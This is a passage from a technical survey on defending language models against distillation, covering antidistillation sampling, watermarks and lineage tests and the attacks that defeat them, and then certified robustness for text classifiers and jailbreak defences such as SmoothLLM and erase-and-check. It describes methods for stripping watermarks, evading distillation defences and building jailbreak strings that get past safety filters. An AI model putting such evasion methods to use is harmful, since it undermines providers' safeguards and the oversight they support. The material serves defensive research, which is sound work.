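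US security agencies joined the accusations on 8 September. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises their advisory, which also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberInsider reports that the agencies advise providers to watch for consumer subscriptions with business-sized traffic, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and automated activity around the clock.

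The Chinese government has called the accusations "baseless", according to AI CERTs. Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers, and outsiders cannot check it against the providers' logs. It is also unclear how much the copying helped. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models further.

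### Anthropic's claim of a 90% to 99% fall

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the data harvested from Claude by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. According to The Tribune, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. It also bans persistent abusers, caps their usage or bills them for blocked queries. Anthropic says that the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1% and that the company has turned away significant revenue.

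These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover only the distillers it detects. If a campaign learned to evade detection, the figures would fall even if extraction had not. The count also leaves out final answers, which a copier can still train on.

Cutting the data a copier collects by 90% can reduce the benefit by much less than 90%. Khilar's student model gained 15.9 points from 10,000 mathematics queries and 7.5 points from 1,000. The experiment was small and used final answers from a dataset, so the proportions may differ for Claude's reasoning, but the first answers a copier collects probably help more than later ones.

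Anthropic said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### Conversations that have already left the service

A provider cannot use account controls to take back answers that customers have already received. A reseller handles every question its customers send and every reply they get, and can keep or sell the logs. Users and app developers can also pass on their own histories. Khilar, for example, trained student models on the ChatGPT replies recorded in WildChat without having to query OpenAI's service. A company that buys logs doesn't need an account that the provider could ban or slow down.

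Someone who buys logs of other people's API queries can't choose the questions, so the logs may cover a wanted skill poorly. Hiding the model's reasoning trace still helps against this kind of copying, because the logs contain only what the API returned.

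## Changing the outputs so that copies fail or can be recognised

A provider that cannot stop copiers from collecting its model's answers can still change those answers, either to make them less useful for training or to add a signal that identifies a model trained on them as a copy. In both cases, the answers must remain useful to paying customers.

### From poisoned predictions to poisoned text

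*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) aims to make copies fail by altering the probabilities that an image classifier returns for every label. A copy learns from these probabilities through gradients, so the defender changes them to turn the resulting gradient as far as possible from the useful direction. The defender also limits the size of the change so that the outputs remain useful to ordinary customers. For instance, the classifier might still put "cat" first but spread the remaining probability misleadingly over the other labels.

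If an API returns only text, the defender has to change the words instead. In 2020, Wallace, Stern and Song, who had copied commercial translation services, tried a defence that generated several translations of a sentence and returned one that stayed close to the original translation but would push a student model's weights in a misleading direction.

### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, applied the idea to reasoning traces. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in model, the proxy student. It chooses a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and computes g, the gradient of the proxy's loss on a set of mathematical texts. Moving the proxy's weights a small step ε along g makes the proxy slightly worse at mathematics. For every possible next token, the provider then calculates

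Δ = [log p(token; worsened proxy) − log p(token; original proxy)] / ε.

A positive Δ means that the worsened proxy gives the token more probability than the original does. For small steps, Δ also measures how fast training the proxy on that token would raise its loss, because both equal the same product of two gradients. Computing Δ for the whole vocabulary takes two runs of the proxy, while calculating the rise in loss directly would take a training step and a fresh test for each token.

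The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp( (1/τ) · log p(token; teacher) + λ · Δ ).

The temperature τ controls how random the choice of token is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher answers as usual. If, at τ = 1, the teacher gives one token 60% and another 40%, and λΔ is higher by 1 for the second, the second token's probability rises to 64%. If it had started at 1%, it would have risen only to 2.7%, so the defence has most effect where the teacher gives tokens similar probabilities.

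Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a proxy and a student with about 3 billion each. The proxy and the student came from different developers, so the defence had to work on a model it was not designed for. For comparison, they also degraded the teacher's answers by raising the temperature. To push the student below its accuracy before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher solved only 20% of the problems. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still solved 70%.

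The method damages the reasoning more than these accuracy figures show. In one published example, a question about a painter's sales, the teacher's trace repeats the word "fiber" and includes a refusal to help with sales calculations, yet the reply after the trace solves the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the method often causes ungrammatical text, nonsensical tokens and loops in the traces. This is a problem for anyone who needs to check the reasoning, though customers who want only the final answer may not mind.

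### Other ways to spoil a reasoning trace

DOGe (Li and colleagues, 2025) builds the defence into the teacher's weights. According to *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), the developer fine-tunes the teacher to keep answering well while making its token probabilities differ as much as possible from those of a proxy student. The resulting traces can be hard to follow because they change topic abruptly or repeat a point in different words.

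Trace rewriting, proposed by Ma and colleagues in 2026, leaves the teacher unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite each finished answer before the customer receives it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* proposes a related method that removes self-talk ("hmm", "wait") from the trace, and reports that it worked against students with up to 32 billion weights. *Hiding in Plain Sight* changes only the few sentences that most affect the teacher's conclusion, in the hope that copiers will not notice.

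Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how these changes affect customers, because it measures only whether the final answer is right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes defended teacher models that reach the right answer through degraded reasoning, sometimes switching language partway through a reply to an English question.

### What a slightly better attacker recovers

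Companies have begun to use defences of this kind. Leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API could add descriptions of made-up tools to a session, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

Libon and colleagues specify the threat model for such a defence by a query budget (the total number of calls to the teacher), a data budget (the number of different prompts the attacker has) and an interface profile (what the API accepts, how the provider processes replies and what it returns). They separate the two budgets because good new prompts take a lot of work to write, while resending an old one only uses another query. They set no limit on what the attacker does on its own machines, such as cleaning replies or training the student, because the provider cannot restrict it.

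A retest of antidistillation sampling used the original models and training set-up on 5,231 school-level maths word problems from GSM8K. It focused on five strengths of the defence at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of problems, no more than 20 percentage points below normal. In the original evaluation, the attacker asked each question once and trained on the unchanged replies. Against that attacker, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. At the higher strengths, the student did worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's replies.

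Much of this protection disappeared when the attacker deleted repeated passages from the replies, which takes no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. The student then did better than an untrained one at all five strengths. When a separate language model also removed nonsensical tokens, the student's accuracy fell only about as much as the teacher's. However, filtering out tokens to which the student model assigned low probability made it perform worse than deleting repetitions alone.

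Libon and colleagues next let the attacker retry problems that the teacher had got wrong. With a budget of 5,231 queries, this helped little, because each retry used a query that could have gone to a new problem. With double that budget (10,462), the student recovered almost all its accuracy at the three lowest strengths.

They then allowed response prefilling as well, starting each of the teacher's replies with a single ordinary word. This raised the student's accuracy by about five percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at all five strengths of the defence. A fixed opening makes the teacher's next words more predictable, so the defence changes fewer of them. Anthropic removed prefilling starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek's API still offers it.

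These results depend on how many queries the evaluator allows the attacker. Libon and colleagues suggest a "matched-utility budget", which gives the attacker at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs to get correct answers. Customers have to ask again whenever the defended teacher fails. If they need an average of 1.5 queries per problem, the attacker gets 1.5 per problem too. A stronger defence therefore gives the attacker a larger budget. With this budget, the student recovered almost completely at the higher defence strengths as well.

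Libon and colleagues interpolated that last result from their other experiments. They also left out problems that the teacher could not solve within 16 attempts, so their estimate of the budget is too low. A more serious limitation is that customers and attackers can retry wrong answers only if they can tell which answers are wrong. GSM8K comes with an answer key, but a copier collecting essays or legal advice would have no such check.

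### Reweighting the replies

An attacker can also train more heavily on some replies than on others. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) builds an adaptive student that weights each reply by how much training on it should improve the student at the target task. This estimate is the gradient product from antidistillation sampling with its sign reversed, calculated on the attacker's own student instead of the provider's proxy. Clear worked solutions get a large weight, while a reply that repeats one word for several lines gets hardly any.

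Allouah and colleagues also proposed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, in which the provider picks each token with probability proportional to

p(token; teacher)^(1−w) · p(token; proxy)^w.

The method makes a token less likely when the teacher gives it much more probability than the proxy does, because such tokens probably carry what a student has yet to learn. Suppose there are two possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the proxy gives them 50% each. With w = 0.65, the provider's probabilities become 68% and 32%. The method runs the proxy once per token and needs no gradients.

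The results on GSM8K were as follows.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 percentage points but the adaptive student's by only five, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. Against the adaptive student, the difference between the two defences is about as large as its statistical uncertainty. However, Product-of-Experts is clearly faster, and a Claude model that graded the traces rated its reasoning as easier to check. On MATH, a harder set of problems, students scored 15% without a defence. With either defence, the ordinary student scored 9% and the adaptive student 13%.

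Allouah and colleagues treat these figures as a lower limit on what an attacker can recover, because a real attacker could also retry questions and rewrite the replies it received, which their adaptive student did not do.

### Training the student further

A company that wants a competitive model would probably keep training the student after it has learned to imitate the teacher. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) followed distillation with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Distillation gives the student some chance of solving harder problems, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them more reliably.

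Javaheri and colleagues used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to its normal level. Immediately after distillation, students trained on the poisoned replies did worse than one trained on normal replies. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up and did better than a student that had received reinforcement learning without distillation, so the poisoned replies had still helped them. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also left the teacher of little use.

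They found much the same for students trained on reasoning that a weak model had reconstructed from the summaries commercial APIs return. The tasks were all mathematical, and all these students had at most 3 billion weights, so the effect may differ for the much larger models that commercial copiers train.

Javaheri and colleagues think no change to individual replies can solve the problem in general. A step in a proof teaches a student model for the same reason it helps a mathematician, so removing it harms both. A provider may accept that loss in a narrow field. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity questions, which reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve a model's cybersecurity skills.

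### Watermarks that a student inherits

Many provenance signals build on the green-list watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model generates each token, a program feeds the preceding few tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary as the green list for that position. The program then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of choosing a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a combined green-token probability of 25% becomes 71%.

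Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text. For a text of T tokens,

z = (number of green tokens − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ))

gives the excess over the expected number in standard deviations. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 130, z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

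The same preceding tokens always produce the same green list, so certain words follow certain others more often than usual in marked text. A student model trained on this text learns the preference, and its own writing contains slightly more green tokens than unmarked text would. Sander and colleagues (2024) called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*.

The inherited preference may be weak, so the owner needs a lot of text from the suspected copy. If 52% of the student's tokens are green where 50% would be normal, z is 0.6 for 200 tokens but reaches 4 for 10,000. The test text also has to resemble the text used for distillation, because the student cannot have learned the green list for a sequence of words that did not appear in its training data. For the same reason, a watermark that selects its list from only one or two preceding tokens should pass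 to a student more easily than one that uses four or five. But lists that depend on fewer tokens are also easier for an outsider to work out.

### Other marks and tests of lineage

GINSEW, which Zhao, Wang and Li proposed in 2023, hides a wave in the teacher's probabilities. The provider splits the vocabulary into two secret groups and makes the combined probability of one group rise and fall along a sine curve. A secret key and the preceding text determine the position on the curve. To test a suspected copy, the provider sorts the copy's outputs by that position and looks for a wave of the same frequency.

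Antidistillation fingerprinting, which Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines a green list with the proxy student from antidistillation sampling. It uses the proxy to estimate which tokens would most strengthen a student's preference for green tokens if the student were trained on them, and favours those tokens. An ordinary watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount and relies on the student learning the pattern.

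Lineage tests leave the answers unchanged. DuFFin, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2026, puts the same diagnostic questions to the teacher and the suspected copy and compares their replies. A provider can therefore use such a test even if it never marked the answers that the copier collected. But two models may also agree because their developers used similar data or because both are right.

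### Removing a mark and making false claims

A copier who suspects a watermark can paraphrase the answers before training on them. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, also tried removing the watermark after training, by cancelling the inherited token preferences as the student model generates text. They reported that this eliminated the watermark and preserved what the student had learned, so a provider cannot count on removal making the copy worse.

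Ownership tests can also implicate innocent developers. Jian Liu and colleagues (2024), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, showed that a dishonest accuser can produce convincing evidence against a model that is not a copy. Some tests check whether the suspect model responds to certain inputs in the same unusual way as the accuser's model. The accuser can choose adversarial examples as those inputs, because they often mislead unrelated models in the same way. Registering the inputs in advance does not prevent this, so whoever judges the claim also has to check how the accuser produced them.

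A student model can learn its teacher's watermark and reproduce it in new text. DITTO, a forgery attack by An and colleagues (2026), exploits this. A watermark in a harmful text therefore does not prove that the watermarked model wrote it.

### Six attacks and ten defences compared

The original tests of these defences used different models, tasks and attackers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a model and ten defences under common conditions. The copier saw only text and, in the main comparisons, sent 1,000 queries. The attack comparison used Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student, while the defence comparison used Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 7B.

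Liu and colleagues tested the output-changing defences against three of the six attacks. SeqKD, the simplest, trains the student on the teacher's answers to a fixed list of queries, most from real conversations. QEDKS starts with a few questions and generates more from templates and the teacher's answers. SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The table gives each student's average percentage accuracy on six public benchmarks.

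| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| SODA | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

Antidistillation sampling reduced the accuracy of the QEDKS student by 3.5 points. No other defence changed a student's accuracy by much more than one point, and two of the changes were increases.

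However, the defences may have had little copying to prevent. In the Llama experiments, the SeqKD student scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000, so it probably owed most of its ability to the model it started from. In the Qwen experiments, the undefended SeqKD student's replies hardly resembled its teacher's, scoring −0.019 on a similarity scale where unrelated texts score about 0. That student was trained with only about 31 small updates, whereas the QEDKS student received about 125 at ten times the learning rate. This difference in training may explain some of the results that Liu and colleagues attribute to how each attack chooses its queries.

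None of the three provenance signals reliably passed to the student models. Antidistillation fingerprinting gave a score of zero for SeqKD and SODA and a negligible score for QEDKS. GINSEW's signal-to-noise ratios were all around 10⁻²⁰ or lower, with or without the watermark.

More worryingly, the green-list watermark test gave almost the same p-value for a QEDKS student trained on marked answers (2.5 × 10⁻⁸) as for one trained on unmarked answers (2.6 × 10⁻⁸). Chance alone should produce a p-value this low about once in 40 million tests, so an owner who had tested only the first student would have believed that the watermark worked. Repetitive text can cause such errors because the formula treats every token as independent evidence. Before relying on such a p-value, the owner should run the same test on comparable models that never trained on marked text.

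DuFFin did worse than guessing at identifying copies. Liu and colleagues compared each model's answers with the teacher's on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies agreed with the teacher on 25%, 25% and 47% of them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not a copy, agreed on 71%. It was a demanding comparison because it belongs to the same family as the teacher and presumably had similar training. But Mistral 7B, from another developer, agreed on 36%, which was also more than two of the copies.

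The benchmark also tested three detectors that examine incoming queries for signs of copying. Two of them, SEAT and the MMD test, which compares a batch of queries with past traffic, flagged every batch of QEDKS queries. SeqKD's queries look like ordinary traffic, and of its 20 batches, MMD flagged none and SEAT flagged one. The third detector, PRADA, flagged one SeqKD batch, no QEDKS batches and one of four harmless batches. With so few harmless batches, the false positive rates are very uncertain. Each batch contained 50 queries, whereas the MMD test had worked well with 1,500 in earlier experiments.

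Finally, Liu and colleagues rewrote the marked answers, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back, before training new SeqKD students on them. The results for the green-list watermark were as follows.

| Training text | p-value of the watermark test | Student's accuracy | Similarity to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 0.31 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Paraphrased | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
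| Translated and back | 0.80 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Rewriting the answers raised the p-value, which weakened the evidence of copying, but it also made the copies worse. The p-value was 0.31 even before rewriting, far too high to support an accusation, so this copier would have done better to leave the answers unchanged.

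## Adversarial training and certified robustness for text

A copied model can also help an attacker find adversarial examples, such as a spam or abusive message with a few words or characters changed to get past a filter. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) tested a film-review classifier built on BERT, which labelled 91% of ordinary reviews correctly but only 20.1% when an attack program could replace words with synonyms.

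A developer can train a classifier on text edited to make it give the wrong answer. Some methods also prove that no edit from a defined set will change the classifier's answer. Such a proof, called a certificate, holds even against an adaptive attacker, as long as the attacker uses only those edits.

### Why text differs from images

In an image, an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see, so limiting the size of the change roughly ensures that the image looks the same. Text is discrete, and no word lies halfway between "good" and "great". Attackers therefore search through combinations of word replacements, and there are far too many to check them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word in a film review up to eight similar replacements, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions.

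Defining "the same meaning" is also hard. If a classifier treats all similar words as identical, a chain of similar words can link words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues joined every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "excellent", "bad" and "terrible".

Attack programs make similar mistakes. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined the replacements one such program made in news texts. About 74% matched the wrong sense of the original word, as if "river bank" had become "river lender", and about 16% matched the right one. Published success rates may therefore include many texts whose meaning the attack changed.

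### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example as it stands. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each example:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x) of loss(x′, y; θ) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is a text with correct label y, and B(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the model should withstand. At each training step, the program searches B(x) for the version on which the current model has the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The model's robustness depends on which alterations the developer allows in B(x) and how thoroughly the program searches it.

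One way to avoid searching through words is to alter the numbers in their embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, shifted the embeddings by

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the embeddings and ε is the length of the shift. This moves the text a short way in the direction that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and needs only one extra gradient calculation.

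Miyato and colleagues trained a classifier on shifted word embeddings to make it more accurate on ordinary text, not to defend it against attacks. A shifted embedding generally matches no real word, and an attacker who types text presumably cannot alter embeddings directly. A variant that also learns from unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. *FreeLB* (2019), which takes several smaller steps through embedding space, raised BERT's average score on a set of language tests from 78.3 to 79.4. Neither result measures resistance to an attacker who swaps words.

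Training against such an attacker requires searching through real substitutions. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and then checked every allowed combination, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

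| Training | No attack | HotFlip attack | Every combination checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |

The adversarially trained model had mostly learned to resist HotFlip. For about half the sentences, typos that HotFlip had missed still changed the model's answer. The gap between accuracy against HotFlip and accuracy with every combination checked was much smaller for synonyms (76.8% versus 74.6%), probably because no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, so HotFlip could search them better.

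Robustness to some kinds of change may also fail to carry over to others. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) trained part-of-speech taggers on nine of its ten kinds of text corruption and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was about 96% on clean text. At the highest level of corruption, it fell to 79% for one left-out kind and 19% for another.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports better transfer for a different design, in which a separate model rewrites the input before the classifier processes it. The rewriting model was trained only on synonym attacks but also helped against character-level attacks. It helped less against an attack that uses a language model to choose replacement words.

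### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces the search with a calculation that covers every allowed change at once. Suppose a word's embedding has only two numbers, a and b. "Good" is (0.4, 0.1) and its only permitted substitute, "fine", is (0.6, 0.3). Whichever word the attacker chooses, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. If the next layer computes 2a − b, the result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The program uses this interval to calculate one for the following layer, and repeats this until it has an interval for the final score. If scores above zero mean "positive review" and the whole final interval is above zero, no permitted substitution can change the answer.

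The intervals are wider than they need to be. In this example, the two words actually give 0.7 and 0.9, but the interval also includes combinations of a and b that belong to neither word. This excess accumulates from layer to layer, so the calculation may fail to certify a model that is in fact robust. To keep the intervals narrow, Jia and colleagues minimised

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · the highest loss that the intervals allow,

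and gradually raised κ during training. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the model provably classifies correctly under every permitted substitution. Their best model, a small convolutional network, gave these results on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy against a search attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
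| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last row means that even a perfect search over the permitted substitutions would reduce the model's accuracy on these reviews by less than one further percentage point. Computing the certificates took five seconds, whereas the search attack took over three hours. However, accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long.

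Huang and colleagues got similar results for typos. Their interval-trained model classified 73.1% of sentences correctly under every combination of up to three typos, compared with 25.8% for the adversarially trained model. Without an attack, the interval-trained model's accuracy was 74.2%, about five points lower than the adversarially trained model's.

These were small networks with few layers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT and could not certify anything useful, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Modern language models are usually much deeper than BERT.

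### Smoothing with random substitutions

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a model's layers. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. An attacker's changes then matter less, because smoothing would have altered many of the same words anyway.

In SAFER, Ye and colleagues give each word a list of up to 100 related words and build each random version by drawing one word from every list. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the program draws from the list for "movie" instead, but the two lists may share 95 of their 100 words. Let q be the smallest share of a word's list that survives any permitted substitution, and let Q be the product of these values over all the words that the attacker may change. No label's share of the vote can then move by more than 1 − Q. The label is therefore certain to stay the same if

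(winner's share) − (runner-up's share) > 2 · (1 − Q).

Suppose a review contains five replaceable words, each with q = 0.95. Then Q is 0.95⁵, or 0.77, and the winner needs a lead of more than 45 percentage points, so a vote of 80% to 20% is enough. With ten such words, the required lead rises to 80 points, and the same vote is no longer enough to certify the prediction.

The program estimates the shares from a sample, so the certificate is statistical. Ye and colleagues set the chance of wrongly certifying a text at 1%. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so they could apply it to BERT, where it certified 87.35% of film reviews against any combination of listed synonyms. On Amazon reviews, a harder task, it certified 24.92% with a smaller network, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds.

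Longer word lists overlap more but add more noise. On film reviews, the smaller network had 88.47% ordinary accuracy and 65.58% certified accuracy with lists of 20 words. With 100 words the figures were 88.09% and 81.16%, and with 1,000 words they fell to 67.54% and 65.13%.

Certified accuracy also depends heavily on which synonyms the attacker may use, so it means little without the list of permitted changes. The 2022 paper on causal intervention certified 76.45% of film reviews with its own smoothing method, about seven points more than the next best method it compared. That comparison included SAFER, which must therefore have scored far below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had reported.

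### Smoothing by hiding words

A real attacker can use words outside the defender's synonym list. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, avoided this problem with RanMASK, which hides random words instead of replacing them. It covers any replacement of up to a certain number of words, including misspellings and unrelated words.

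Suppose an attacker changes five words in a 40-word news item and each random copy shows only four of the 40 words. The chance that none of the changed words is visible is

(35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 57%.

The votes on at most 43% of the copies can then change, so the correct label keeps its majority if it would have received at least 93% of the votes without the attack. RanMASK hides so much of the text because, with half the words visible, only about 2% of copies would hide all five changed words, and the certificate would fail.

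Zeng and colleagues certified more than half the texts in a news dataset against any change to five words, and more than half of a set of film-review sentences against any change to two. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that certifying the median news text against five changes required hiding 90% of the words, which gave 91.1% accuracy on unaltered texts. Hiding 40% gave 96.2% accuracy but protected against only one changed word. Hiding words works for news topics because a few visible words, such as "striker" and "goal", are often enough to identify the subject. It would suit a toxicity filter less well if hiding one "not" could reverse a sentence's meaning.

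Tests against real attacks can make random masking look stronger than it is. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model resisted attacks best when it used a single masked copy of the input, and became more vulnerable when it voted over more copies. The attacks probably failed because randomness in the model's answers disrupted their search, and averaging over several copies reduced that randomness. The certificates remain valid because they are proofs and don't depend on whether a particular attack succeeds.

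*RobustMask* (2025) adapts masking certificates to the models that rank search results. This can protect search engines from pages that use a few planted words to rise in the rankings.

### SmoothLLM

Certificates that cover only a few changed words do not suit jailbreaks. A spammer has to keep a message readable, but someone attacking a chat assistant can add a string of nonsense longer than the request itself. An assistant also writes whole replies, so there is no single label to vote on.

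*SmoothLLM* (2023) adapts smoothing to this case. The system makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and generates a reply to every copy. A judge, which may be a simple program, marks each reply as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority verdict. Automatically generated attack strings tend to stop working when a few characters change, so most copies should produce a refusal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced the success of two automated attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to nearly zero.

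The vote helps only if the random changes stop most copies of the attack. Suppose the system uses ten copies and each independently has a 20% chance of producing a jailbroken reply. The chance that at least six do so is about 0.6%. If each copy has a 60% chance, the chance that at least six do so is about 63%, so the vote makes the attack slightly more likely to succeed.

SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on GCG, which builds strings using gradients, and PAIR, which writes prompts in ordinary language, and found that their success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimates the failure rate from data on known attacks. This is more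 realistic, but an adaptive attacker could look for a prompt that still works after such changes, and the certificate would not apply to it.

Random typos also make harmless prompts harder to answer. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead uses rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness. However, *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that this requires a second language model, which adds computation and may itself need defending.

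### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a certificate that requires no assumption about how attacks respond to random changes. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which is a model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. If an attacker adds text to a harmful prompt to deceive the filter, removing exactly that text restores the original prompt. Erase-and-check therefore removes tokens in every permitted way, runs the filter on each result and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

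To defend against an attack that adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a prompt, the program runs 21 checks: first on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed 20. If the attacker added six tokens, the seventh check runs on the original harmful prompt. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the added tokens.

The number of checks grows quickly when the added text can be elsewhere in the prompt. The figures below are for a prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker added up to 20.

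| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,800 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than 5 × 10²⁰ |

The last figure comes from the number of ways to choose 20 tokens out of 100. Checking every combination at a million per second would take about 17 million years. Even with short prompts and a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered tokens.

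The certificate is only as good as the filter. In symbols, for any added text α within the length limit,

average detection rate on P + α ≥ the filter's average detection rate on P,

where P is a harmful prompt without an attack. With Meta's Llama 2 as the filter, the rate on clean harmful prompts was 92%, so the method certified 92%. For the other 8%, the attacker may not need to add anything. A smaller model, DistilBERT, trained for the task, detected all 120 of its test prompts. These came from the same collection as its training prompts, and a filter with a true miss rate of 2.5% would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 120. Harmful requests in a different style could be much harder to detect.

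Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version of it, whereas smoothing requires a majority. Kumar and colleagues showed that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify suffixes at most half as long. They could use the stricter rule because hardly anyone would attack the filter to get a harmless prompt rejected. But every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm, since shortening a harmless prompt can make it look harmful, as when "How do I kill a running program?" becomes "How do I kill". If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of shortened prompts independently, it would reject about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and about 83% with 1,800.

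Errors on similar texts are not independent, and a developer can train the filter to accept shortened versions of harmless prompts. A DistilBERT filter trained this way accepted 98% of harmless prompts when the program removed up to 20 tokens from the end, and Llama 2 accepted 97%. The harmless prompts were simple requests written by ChatGPT and averaged about 14 tokens, so acceptance rates may be lower in real conversations.

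A provider can save time by checking only some of the shortened prompts, but then loses the certificate. Checking a random 30% still detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. But the attack targeted only the filter, and one designed against the random checks might do better.

### Newer certificates and attacks outside the proof

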